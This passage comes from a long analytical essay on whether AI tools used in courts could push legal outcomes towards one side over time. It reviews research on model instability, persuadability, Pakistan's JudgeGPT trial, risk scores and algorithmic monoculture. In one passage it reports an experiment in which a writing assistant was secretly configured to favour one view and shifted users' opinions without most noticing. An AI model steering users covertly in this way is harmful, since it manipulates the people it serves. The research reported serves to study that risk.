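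Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals. Its results in the war-crimes case were closer to those of 91 law students who had decided the same case than to the judges', and they write that nobody thinks students make better judges than professionals. This argument isn't very convincing, because experienced judges may be better overall and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision.

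The judges' explanations in the car-accident case are more useful, because they show that departures from the law had different causes. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who did not choose the expected law, 14 had looked at where the parties lived at the time of the trial, after the driver had moved, instead of at the time of the accident. That looks like a plain mistake, and no litigant has a right to benefit from one. But the two Wyoming judges who avoided the cap both relied openly on a public policy exception, a legal reason that the other side could have challenged on appeal.

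A tool that corrected the first kind of departure would be an improvement. If it also stopped judges from thinking of the exception, something valuable might be lost, and nobody could tell which had happened from the size of the overall shift. Legislators sometimes write a strict rule because they expect judges to soften it with exceptions. If judges stopped doing so, legislators could rewrite the rule, but only if somebody told them that judges had stopped.

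### Do models give stable answers?

A tool can only push outcomes in one direction if it favours the same side fairly reliably. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this on 500 close cases, all US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. One model condensed each case into five paragraphs with the names changed, and three other models then answered who should win. Each model answered each question 20 times, with identical wording and the randomness setting at zero.

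Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed only in how much weight they gave the same arguments. A judge who read just one of these answers could not tell that a second request might have produced the opposite.

But an unstable model can still favour one side unless its answers split evenly. Suppose that it favours the landlord in 14 of 20 runs on the same question. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme would call it unstable, but over many such cases landlords would win 70% of the time, the same rate as with the imaginary tool in the earlier example.

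Across all their answers, any two of the three models picked the same winner 70% to 79% of the time, but each model agreed with the actual court only 46% to 54% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer two explanations. Similar training may have given the models similar preferences, which would support the idea that different AI products lean the same way. Or the five-paragraph summaries may have favoured one side in each question, and all three models followed them. If the second explanation is right, the results are less worrying about the models themselves, but courts that ask AI to summarise files have more reason for concern, because a summary could favour one side.

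Small changes in wording can also affect a model's answers. According to Posner and Saran, Choi found that models are highly sensitive to how a question is phrased and often disagree with each other, and Waldon and colleagues found that slight rewording could produce markedly different answers to legal questions. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports similar inconsistency when models judge the ordinary meaning of words in legal texts, and finds that their judgments match human opinion moderately at best. The problem persists in newer systems. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 models on four non-legal tasks that involved judging other models' output, and found that rewording the instruction reduced agreement on all four.

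GPT-5 still got a perfect score in the car-accident case when its instructions said it was taking part in an experiment. This suggests that the strongest models are consistent when the law gives a definite answer, and unstable mainly in close cases. Close cases matter most for a gradual shift, and some tendencies do seem to persist in them. *LEXam* (2025), a set of tests built from 340 law exams, had four models grade answers. GPT-4o was consistently the most generous, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were stricter, and the models differed most from human graders where the humans themselves disagreed. Grading exams is different from deciding court cases, but a tendency to favour some outcomes only in close cases would look roughly like this.

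### When one side argues better

The Irish Times reported in June 2026 that AI "judges" can be "very persuadable" (*Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI*, 2026). The study it covered, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026), used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments. Then 20 models, counting versions with different settings separately, acted as judge, each reading the facts and one argument from each side.

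Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won half the time if only the merits counted. Instead, the stronger advocate in a pairing typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

The larger, newer commercial models were harder to sway than most, and their preferences were more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro each had a statistically significant preference for one party in 11 to 13 of the 15 close cases, regardless of who was arguing. Only about half of these preferences were for the side that had won in court. Fifteen cases are far too few to show whether the models favour any type of litigant.

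Even these models were not immune to irrelevant details. When Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, the large commercial models changed their decision in 11% to 18% of trials. The worst of the small models changed in 58%. (For this test they used Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had withdrawn the earlier version.)

Models may also favour arguments based on the wording of the law. Submissions that relied mainly on wording did better than those that relied mainly on the law's purpose, which would fit the formalism in Posner and Saran's experiments. But Suttle and Lillis warn that advocates may turn to purpose when the wording is against them, so those submissions could have done worse because their cases were weaker.

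Being persuadable is part of a judge's job, and the experiment had no human judges for comparison. Two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side, but they agreed on the better one in only 100 of 180 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate overall, as the models did. Neither put GPT-4o last, although the models consistently ranked it least persuasive, so the models may be responding to qualities that lawyers do not value.

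Random assignment kept the advantage from helping any particular kind of party, but courts do not randomise in this way. In debt collection, for example, one side usually has a lawyer and the other usually does not, so a tool that rewards the better-written submission would tend to favour the same side repeatedly. Human judges also read these unequal submissions, and some make allowances for people without lawyers. Outcomes would shift if the tool made larger or smaller allowances than judges do.

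## How much do AI suggestions change what judges and officials decide?

A tool that favours one side can change outcomes only if judges and officials act on what it produces. Whether they do probably depends on what the tool does. A defendant's risk score is clearly a suggestion, which a judge can quickly reject. A list of precedents looks more like a fact about the law, and a judge cannot object to the omission of a case they don't know about.

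A lean could reach a signed decision in at least five ways:

| What the tool provides | How a lean could get in | What the judge or official would have to do to notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources | The search ranks one side's precedents higher or misses the other side's | Search again with a different tool |
| A summary | It leaves out facts that help one side | Read the original file |
| An answer to a question | The wording of the question, or the vendor's hidden instructions, invites one answer | Ask the opposite question and compare the answers |
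| A first draft | It proposes a result and supplies reasons for it | Write down a decision and reasons before opening the draft |
| A risk score | It labels someone "high risk" using a cut-off that somebody else chose | Find out how often people with that label actually reoffend |

Most of these checks repeat the work the tool is meant to save, such as reading the whole file to test a summary. People with heavy caseloads have the most reason to use a tool, but they also have the least time to check it.

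### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

The largest experiment so far with a language model in working courts took place in Pakistan. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that the researchers built with the country's judiciary. For each question, the software searches 128,292 court opinions and 943 statutes and passes the ten best-matching passages to the model. A hidden instruction tells the model to cite only cases it has been given. If the most helpful precedent for one side ranks eleventh in the search, the judge will probably not see it.

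The experiment covered 1,559 trial judges in 118 district courts, about half of all the trial judges in Pakistan. All had volunteered, and the researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

| Group | Judges | Extra logins per judge | Extra prompts per judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JudgeGPT and training in how to use it | 1,197 | 56 | 212 |
| JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law | 180 | 10 | 25 |
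| The general course only | 182 | No access | No access |

The training, six 90-minute evening lectures, had a far larger effect on use than access alone. The number of people who logged in to JudgeGPT fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 with accounts. Some judges may have switched to newer chatbots.

In a follow-up survey, 55% of the judges in the third group said they also used AI in their judicial work at least once or twice a week, and detection software classified 15% of the text in their opinions as AI-generated. The experiment therefore compares judges who used more AI with judges who used less.

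Mehmood and colleagues report that JudgeGPT made courts faster. Official records count closed cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts where many judges had received the tool and training in early 2024 with districts where few had. In districts where 20% of judges had received them, courts closed about 1,848 more cases a year, or 6.3% of the average.

There are reasons to doubt that number. The researchers randomised judges, not districts, and a district's share of trained judges also depended on how many had volunteered. By their calculation, the result means each trained judge closed about 460 extra cases a year, a third more than usual. Yet the average trained judge had sent only a little over 200 prompts after 40 weeks, so the tool would have to produce more than one extra closed case per prompt. In the summary statistics, the share of trained judges in a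 district averages 1.68 and reaches 48, but a share cannot exceed 1, so the data behind the estimate may contain an error.

The results on quality are reassuring but weak. Appeals per closed case fell by less than 1%, which could be chance. These appeals went to other judges in the same district courts, and reversals by higher courts may take years to appear. The researchers also used a language model to compare opinions that 259 judges wrote before and after the experiment began. The model rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges with JudgeGPT and 42% for the third group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's ratings about as often as they agreed with each other. A separate test found no clear change in biased language about women or religion.

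None of these measures shows which side won. Mehmood and colleagues do not report whether judges with JudgeGPT convicted more defendants, refused bail more often or sided more often with plaintiffs. Suppose the tool had led judges to refuse bail in an extra 3% of cases, with careful reasons each time. The opinions might have read better, the cases might have closed sooner and the appeal rate might hardly have moved, so the published results would look much the same either way. Because the tool was assigned at random, comparing the groups' rulings would be the most direct test yet of whether a language model shifts legal outcomes.

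### What the judges asked for

The chat logs give some idea of how much influence JudgeGPT could have had. In nearly 60% of prompts, judges asked it to explain the law or a procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the substance and wanted help with the writing, such as correcting the grammar of an order.

In another fifth of the prompts, judges delegated a substantial part of the judging. They gave the facts and asked what to decide, or asked for reasons or a whole opinion with little guidance of their own. One asked whether a man accused of smuggling was entitled to bail. A language model sorted the prompts into these categories without seeing JudgeGPT's replies, so the logs do not show how often the judges followed its advice.

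Trained judges delegated part of the judging to JudgeGPT in a fifth of their prompts, but in a much smaller share of their cases. Judges in the study decided about 115 cases a month, or roughly 1,060 in 40 weeks. A fifth of the average trained judge's 200 prompts is 40, so even if each of those concerned a different case, the judge would have done so in about 4% of cases. The figure for AI as a whole could be higher, because judges may have put similar questions to other chatbots.

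Requests for an explanation of the law are more common and harder to assess. A judge might ask a tool when courts grant bail in smuggling cases, then personally decide whether to grant it. If the answer describes the test too strictly, the judge may refuse bail because of it, even without asking the tool what to decide.

### Wikipedia articles and Irish judgments

An experiment in Ireland tested whether making a precedent easier to find changes what judges write. For *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning*, Thompson, Luo and colleagues (2024) had law students and academics write Wikipedia articles about 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions. The researchers paired decisions on different topics from the same area of law, with similar ages and citation records. They then published one randomly chosen article from each pair and kept the other 77 offline.

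Publishing an article increased citations of the decision by 23%, though a difference that large could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The effect was concentrated in the High Court, where citations rose by 66%, an increase very unlikely to be due to chance. Thompson and colleagues found no effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. They suggest that High Court judges are under more time pressure, since their court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, compared with one for every 26 in the higher courts.

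The 66% increase amounts to only about ten extra High Court citations a month across all 77 decisions. The researchers published most of the articles in May 2020 and stopped counting citations that December, so they could not tell whether the effect lasted.

The Irish Times' *Research suggesting Wikipedia may influence legal reasoning of Irish judges ‘clearly wrong’* reported in July 2022 that judicial sources rejected the research. One said judges work from the authorities and written submissions the parties give them, not from Google. The same source objected that well-known cases appear in many places, so citing one does not prove that anyone read about it on Wikipedia. Several former judicial assistants also dismissed the research, and one said she had never known a judge she worked with to use Wikipedia for a judgment.

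Randomisation largely answers the point about well-known cases, because the decisions without published articles had previously been cited about as often as those with them. The point about submissions is stronger. Lawyers may have found the cases on Wikipedia and put them in their submissions, which the judges then read carefully. Wikipedia would still have influenced the judgments, but through the lawyers. Thompson and colleagues accept this possibility but could not test it because they had no access to the lawyers' filings.

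If that is what happened, it weakens one of the main protections against bias in a judge's research tool. Opposing lawyers can supply a precedent that the judge's tool missed, but only if their own tools found it.

The experiment measured citations, and a judge can add a citation without changing the outcome of a case. Thompson and colleagues also found that the wording of the articles influenced the wording of judgments, which suggests that some readers did more than follow a link to the original case. Neither finding shows that anyone won or lost because of Wikipedia.

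### Summaries and highlighting

AI summaries had no measurable effect on work quality in an experiment with 206 law students. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked the students questions about three complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting of important words, or both. Highlighting alone reduced the time needed by about 30% without lowering quality, while the summary alone did not change speed. In a parallel study with the same students, highlighting did not change how they divided their time between sections of a document.

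This is good news for highlighting, but it is weak evidence about the summaries that worry critics. The students always had the full complaint on screen beside the questions. Nielsen and colleagues also used only complaints whose summaries two lawyers had both rated good enough to publish, which excluded 42 of the original 100. A judge who reads a two-page summary instead of a 200-page file could miss facts that the summary omits. To measure that risk, researchers would have to give some judges a summary that omits a fact helpful to one side and see whether their rulings change.

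Two of the four researchers worked for Thomson Reuters, which supplied the tool, although their contract guaranteed academic freedom and a Swiss university paid for the experiment.

### Risk scores in bail and sentencing

Courts have used risk scores for much longer than language models. These scores use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or offend again, and most rely on fairly simple statistics. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

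The first randomised trial in a working court covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American score. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time. That figure overstates the recommendations' influence, because judges often made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. The trial found no significant difference in how often judges were too harsh or too lenient with and without the recommendations, as measured by who went on to reoffend.

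Results elsewhere were more mixed. Nielsen and colleagues, who also reviewed the field studies, describe that trial and three others:

| Place | Method | What happened when judges received risk scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | Randomised trial | Little overall change in bail decisions |
| Polk County, Iowa | Randomised trial | More release without money bail, but also more high money bail |
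| Travis County, Texas | Comparison around a sudden policy change | More release without money bail and less detention before trial |
| Virginia | Sentencing before and after | Results changed for defendants labelled low risk compared with those labelled high risk, but total incarceration did not fall |

The Iowa and Virginia results show that a score may make judges more lenient with some people and harsher with others while the overall rate barely changes. Anyone who looked only at the overall rate would wrongly conclude that judges had ignored the score.

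Viljoen and colleagues reviewed 22 studies and found that risk scores were associated with a small reduction in incarceration. But at least half of the studies had serious weaknesses, and according to Nielsen and colleagues, the effect was no longer statistically significant once the reviewers excluded the weaker ones.

Judges often override risk scores, and they do so systematically. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia departed from the recommendations to be more lenient with young defendants and harsher with Black defendants. Following the advice selectively could shift outcomes even if the tool itself were neutral. If judges accept a neutral tool's advice mainly when it supports what they already wanted to do, it makes their own preferences look scientifically justified.

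Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some predicted misconduct better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they made good use of details it did not have, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, partly because they gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. A court that discouraged all overrides would also discourage the ones that improve predictions.

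Officials can be just as independent of a tool's suggestions. Nielsen and colleagues cite an estimate that about half of the practitioners required to use risk assessments filled in the form only to comply, and often made decisions inconsistent with it.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see no sign of widespread automation bias in this research. They point out that the influence of Virginia's scores declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges gradually stopped thinking for themselves. This decline is probably the strongest evidence against high uptake, because it comes from real judges using the scores with real defendants over several years.

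The evidence on risk scores may not apply to language models. A judge weighs a risk score against an impression already formed from the file and the hearing, but a research memo from a language model helps to form that impression. The memo also gives reasons that the judge can adopt, which a score does not.

Judges are not generally resistant to suggestions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an older study in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. Experiments have also found that judges are susceptible to anchoring, in which their estimates shift towards a number they have just seen, even an irrelevant one. Judges may ignore risk scores because they distrust the source, in which case a tool they trust more could have a larger effect.

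### First drafts and law clerks

A draft may influence the person who edits it. In the best-known experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked about 1,500 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to favour one answer. These people were more likely to argue for that answer, and their own opinions in a survey afterwards had also shifted towards it.

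*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a later paper by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, describes two more experiments, on political questions such as the death penalty. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not notice its bias. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the effect, which is a problem for courts that rely on telling judges to be careful.

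But the size of these effects can't be applied directly to courts, because the participants were members of the public writing short posts with nothing at stake. Judges have evidence, legal training, arguments from both sides and a duty to give reasons that an appeal court may read. A judge who decides before asking for a draft, as Xavier Rodriguez says he does, should also be harder to sway than someone who decides while writing.

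Law clerks are a closer comparison, since they have written memos and drafts for American judges for more than a century. *Legal Rasputins?* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2019) used political donations to estimate how liberal or conservative US Supreme Court clerks were. Justices tend to hire clerks who agree with them, so the study separated the clerks' influence from the effect of hiring by testing whether the same justice voted differently in years with more liberal or more conservative clerks.

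"Legal Rasputins? Law Clerk Influence on Voting at the US Supreme Court" found that clerks' political views had a modest effect on justices' votes overall and a larger one in high-profile cases and cases that closely divided the court. If young clerks can influence experienced justices with lifetime appointments, an AI tool doing similar work would very likely influence at least some judges.

The comparison between clerks and AI tools has limits. Justices choose their clerks, can argue with them and know roughly what they think, so they may discount a memo because of the clerk's politics. That is difficult with a tool whose political lean nobody has measured. But a clerk may be more persuasive in person than software on a screen. Clerks also change every year and differ between chambers, so they influence decisions in different directions. A shared AI tool could affect each judge less and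 still produce a larger shift overall by moving them in the same direction.

### What level of uptake is plausible?

For risk scores, an uptake between 0 and about 0.2 seems reasonable, where 1 means people follow the tool completely. The lower end comes from the Wisconsin trial. The upper end is a rough estimate from a laboratory experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. Participants who saw algorithmic advice changed their predictions in 7% of cases. Assuming they initially disagreed with the advice in a third of cases and only ever changed towards it, they switched in about a fifth of those disagreements.

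The earlier example of imaginary landlord courts assumed an uptake of 0.5, which is higher than anything these studies support for judges. If uptake were 0.2 and everything else stayed the same, landlords would win 720 extra cases per 100,000 instead of 1,800. At 0.05, they would win 180 extra cases.

When a judge asks a chatbot what to decide, uptake could be anywhere from 0 to nearly 1. But such requests may be rare. If judges delegated 4% of cases, as the rough calculation for Pakistan suggests, and followed the tool every time, landlords would win about 240 extra cases per 100,000:

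0.04 × 0.3 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.0024

Strong influence in a few cases and weak influence in many could therefore produce shifts of similar size.

The largest gap in the evidence is on AI legal research and summaries. The Irish experiment suggests that easily available sources can affect what busy judges cite, but it did not measure results, so it gives no figure for uptake. The law students' experiment found no harm from good summaries that people could check at a glance. Neither experiment shows how a judge decides after reading an AI summary and looking up the cases the tool suggests. Judges probably use AI this way much more often than they ask it who should win.

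## Would small shifts add up or cancel out?

If a tool gives landlords a few hundred extra wins per 100,000 cases every year, the total number of affected tenants keeps rising, but the gap between landlords' new and old win rates stays the same. That gap grows only if this year's rulings change how people argue, decide or settle next year's cases. Several features of the legal system could widen the gap, while others would narrow it.

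### Precedent and the data that tools use

Small shifts could add up through precedent, and even a trial ruling that binds nobody may persuade the next judge. If an appeals court, helped by an AI memo, reads a repair clause slightly in landlords' favour, later judges start from that reading, and a tool that also favours landlords may suggest another small step. After ten such steps the law may be far from where it began, even though each ruling stayed close to the one before it.

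Judges' biases can offset one another. Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *The Evolution of Common Law*, modelled appeal judges who each favour one kind of litigant. With some effort, these judges can distinguish a precedent, which means finding a factual difference that justifies another result. A judge who favours tenants might distinguish a landlord-friendly precedent because this landlord knew about the damage. The rule then depends on one more fact. In the model, opposing biases cancel out on average and the law becomes more precise. Gennaioli and Shleifer call this the Cardozo theorem, after the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who thought that friction between diverse judges improved the law.

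The theorem depends on that diversity. If a shared tool moved both landlord-friendly and tenant-friendly judges towards landlords, fewer judges would want to distinguish the new precedents, and part of the bias would remain. The theorem also depends on how courts change the law. *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, by the same two economists, models courts that replace old rules outright, and finds that the rules become unstable and rarely converge on efficient ones. Neither model includes AI, but together they suggest that the law corrects itself only under some conditions.

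AI adds another link between past and future decisions. A research tool can show one judge's AI-assisted ruling to another judge as soon as the publisher adds it to the database, and developers may later train new models on the same rulings. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), an article about Brazil, China and the United States rather than the Pakistani chatbot, raises this concern about a Chinese system in which AI-influenced decisions become future training data. The effect would start small, since older rulings far outnumber new ones, but it would be larger in a tool that ranked recent rulings first. Developers could not easily leave out AI-assisted rulings, because few judges disclose which rulings they used AI for.

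### Do different tools lean the same way?

Algorithmic monoculture is computer scientists' term for many decision-makers relying on the same system. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can do harm even if the system is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, one after the other. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them a little more accurately. If both use the algorithm, the second firm often has to take the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own ranking would have given it an independent opinion. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they hire weaker candidates than if both had used their own rankings.

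That result does not carry over directly to courts, because one judge's ruling does not take a case away from another judge. The loss may be modest even in hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss for a related market and concluded that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in that market. But courts depend on independent opinions, so an appeal is less useful if the appeal judge's tool misses the same precedent as the trial judge's.

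Buying tools from different companies would help small shifts cancel out only if the companies' models differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Courts may therefore get less variety as they move to better models.

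Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 forecasting questions. All three overestimated it, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Part of this correlation comes from how it is measured, since two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. For a gradual shift, the shared direction of the errors matters more than their correlation.

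*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement researchers expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they include. Two models may agree simply because some questions are easy. This also makes it harder to interpret the 70% to 79% agreement that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found between models on close appeals. Two independent models that chose each side half the time would agree in 50% of cases, but some of those appeals may have been easier than the judges' split votes suggest.

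Spiro also tested whether the models' bias had spread to people, and found no clear sign that it had in 179 questions that were open on a forecasting website when ChatGPT was released. But the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Spiro estimated, and it used forecasts from early 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. The site's users were also collectively much more accurate than any of the three models. Judges with less reason to distrust a tool might behave differently.

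### Settlements and the pace of legal change

Many disputes settle before a ruling, for an amount that depends on what the parties expect a judge to do. Suppose a tenant with a 50% chance of winning sues a landlord for $10,000, and a trial would cost each side $1,000. The tenant should accept anything above $4,000, and the landlord should pay anything up to $6,000. If the tenant's chance falls to 48%, the range becomes $3,800 to $5,800. A small shift in rulings against tenants would then also reduce what they receive in settlements.

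Parties respond to the rulings they expect. The US Sentencing Reform Act of 1984 was meant to reduce differences in sentencing between judges. According to Blass, in *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, it unexpectedly led most criminal defendants to take plea deals instead of risking a sentence under the new guidelines. Settlements spread a shift to more people, but they don't make the next ruling more extreme because they set no precedent. Parties also have to know that rulings have changed, and a company with thousands of tenants would probably notice before any of the tenants did.

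AI may also reduce the number of settlements. If it cut each side's trial costs to $300 in the original example, the settlement range would shrink from $4,000–$6,000 to $4,700–$5,300, leaving less room for agreement when the two sides judge their chances differently. In *Hyperlaw*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) argues that more disputes would then go to trial, giving courts more opportunities to change precedent. He expects the law to change fastest on accidents, defamation and other wrongs between people who usually have no contract. Where people do make contracts, AI could prevent disputes by helping lawyers write more complete ones. The overall effect is therefore unclear. Courts might slow the process by raising fees or restricting who can sue.

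Thompson's argument is about how fast the law changes, not in which direction. More trials would give a tool that leans toward one side more chances to influence precedent, but the losing side would also have more chances to challenge the result.

### More cases and less practice

Heavy caseloads could make judges rely more on AI, and AI may already be increasing caseloads. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. They found a sharp rise in cases in which at least one side had no lawyer:

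| Measure | Before capable chatbots | Most recent figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | About 11% | 16.8% (fiscal year 2025) |
| Number of these cases a year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal year 2025) |
| Recorded filings, orders and other events per case in its first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (mid-2025) |
| Total of these events per court | Baseline | 158% higher (mid-2025) |
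| Complaints with detectable AI text, including those by lawyers | 0.1% | 18% (early 2026) |

Almost all of the extra cases came from plaintiffs. The increase was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. There was essentially no increase in patent and securities cases, which need specialist knowledge. This pattern is consistent with AI causing the increase. But everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so Shah and Levy had no comparison group and do not claim to have proved that AI was the cause.

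So far, the extra cases have not obviously changed how such cases end. Among those that finished within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before the change and 63% after it, while the share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%. The share finishing within 180 days also stayed about the same, so courts closed roughly twice as many of these cases. Judges and their staff must have worked more, spent less time on each case or taken time from other work. The data do not show whether they used AI to keep up.

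The figures for AI-written text are less certain. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors disproportionately flag writing by non-native English speakers and often miss paraphrased AI text. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, which suggests few false alarms. But their sample contains too few complaints by people without lawyers, whose writing the detector might misclassify more often.

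Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a Stanford study of four state courts, published in November 2026, in which one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara County complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated their detectors on filings in which judges had found invented citations and on complaints written before ChatGPT. They estimated that more than a third of the 2026 Santa Clara complaints they examined showed signs of AI drafting, up from almost none in 2022. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco together, excluding debt collection.

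Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports that in Santa Clara, the share of complaints with signs of AI among people without lawyers rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026. About a third of lawyers' complaints also showed signs of AI. These figures don't measure whether people are filing more complaints. Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* reports that civil filings in US state courts rose from 11.3 million in 2022 to 12.5 million in 2023, mainly because of contract disputes. Court administrators do not know whether AI was the reason.

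Judges with heavier caseloads may plausibly rely more on AI tools, but there is little evidence that they do. Speakers at a Stanford conference described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings, and state judges trying AI to cope (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). The Irish Wikipedia experiment also suggests a link, because the articles affected citations only in the court whose judges had the least help. Neither source measures whether judges follow a tool more closely as their caseloads grow.

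If staff lose skills by relying on AI, a shift could become harder to correct. A clerk who drafts an order from scratch has to find the precedents and work out why one side should win. Editing AI drafts gives clerks less practice at this, so they may become worse at noticing a missing argument. After some years, few people in the office might be able to check the tool without using another AI tool. This argument rests on reasoning, not on measurements of court staff. Offices could limit the loss by having new clerks draft some orders without AI.

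### What would push outcomes back?

Appeals and opposing lawyers are good at catching visible errors. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, had counted more than 1,200 cases worldwide in which courts penalised people for AI errors. Judges make such errors too. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 Georgia appeal decision about a trial court order that relied on nonexistent cases. Anyone can check whether a cited case exists, but an appeal court has no similar test for whether AI made a reasonable order slightly more favourable to landlords.

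Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that he worries about AI producing arguments that nobody should rely on, even when the cases they cite are real. He also thinks AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. This help could give tenants without lawyers some of the protection that opposing counsel provides, though less if they use the same model as the judge.

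Competing tools could provide some of the missing variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions about the same person. A court system could therefore give judges different tools without necessarily accepting less accurate ones. It would first have to check that the tools disagree on close cases, since tools with different brand names might not.

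Legislatures can reverse a trend in rulings by changing the law, although someone has to notice the trend first. Lawyers may then adapt in ways that legislators did not expect. Blass describes laws that limited payments for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases. Lawyers found new ways to calculate economic losses, and awards for those losses rose sharply, which offset part of the intended saving. Lawyers on the losing side of an AI-driven shift would have the same incentive to look for other ways to win.

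Turnover also helps shifts cancel out if the new judges or models lean differently from the old ones. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5, for example, could reverse part of a shift towards plaintiffs in disputes like the car accident case Posner and Saran use. But newer models may increasingly lean the same way, as Posner and Saran expect with formalism. New judges who learned the law with the same tools would also bring less variety.

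### An invented model

A simple model shows how these forces could combine. Suppose judges and research tools rely on a stock of citable decisions, and new decisions replace a fraction *r* of it each year. The new decisions lean *d* percentage points further towards landlords than the existing stock. Appeals, lawyers and legislators remove a fraction *c* of the accumulated gap each year. Then:

next year's gap = this year's gap + (r × d) − (c × this year's gap)

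With 10% of decisions replaced each year and a lean of 2 points, the gap grows by 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points in the first year. If correction removes 5% of the gap each year, the gap stops growing at 0.2 / 0.05 = 4 points, because the amount removed then equals the amount added.

| Years since the tool arrived | No correction | 5% correction a year | 20% correction a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.0 points | 0.9 points | 0.7 points |
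| 10 | 2.0 points | 1.6 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 4.0 points | 2.6 points | 1.0 points |
| 50 | 10.0 points | 3.7 points | 1.0 points |

The three columns differ little for the first five years, but the correction rate has a large effect over the long run. If loss of skill reduced it from 5% to 2%, the gap would eventually settle at 10 points instead of 4. If cheaper litigation doubled both the replacement rate and the correction rate, the gap would still settle at 4 points, but sooner.

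The most important assumption is that each new decision starts from the law as it then stands, including any earlier shift, and the tool adds another 2 points. If judges always started from the original law instead, new decisions and the stock would both stay within 2 points of it. With 5% correction, the gap would settle at about 1.3 points. Real courts probably fall between these cases, depending on how closely judges follow recent precedent.

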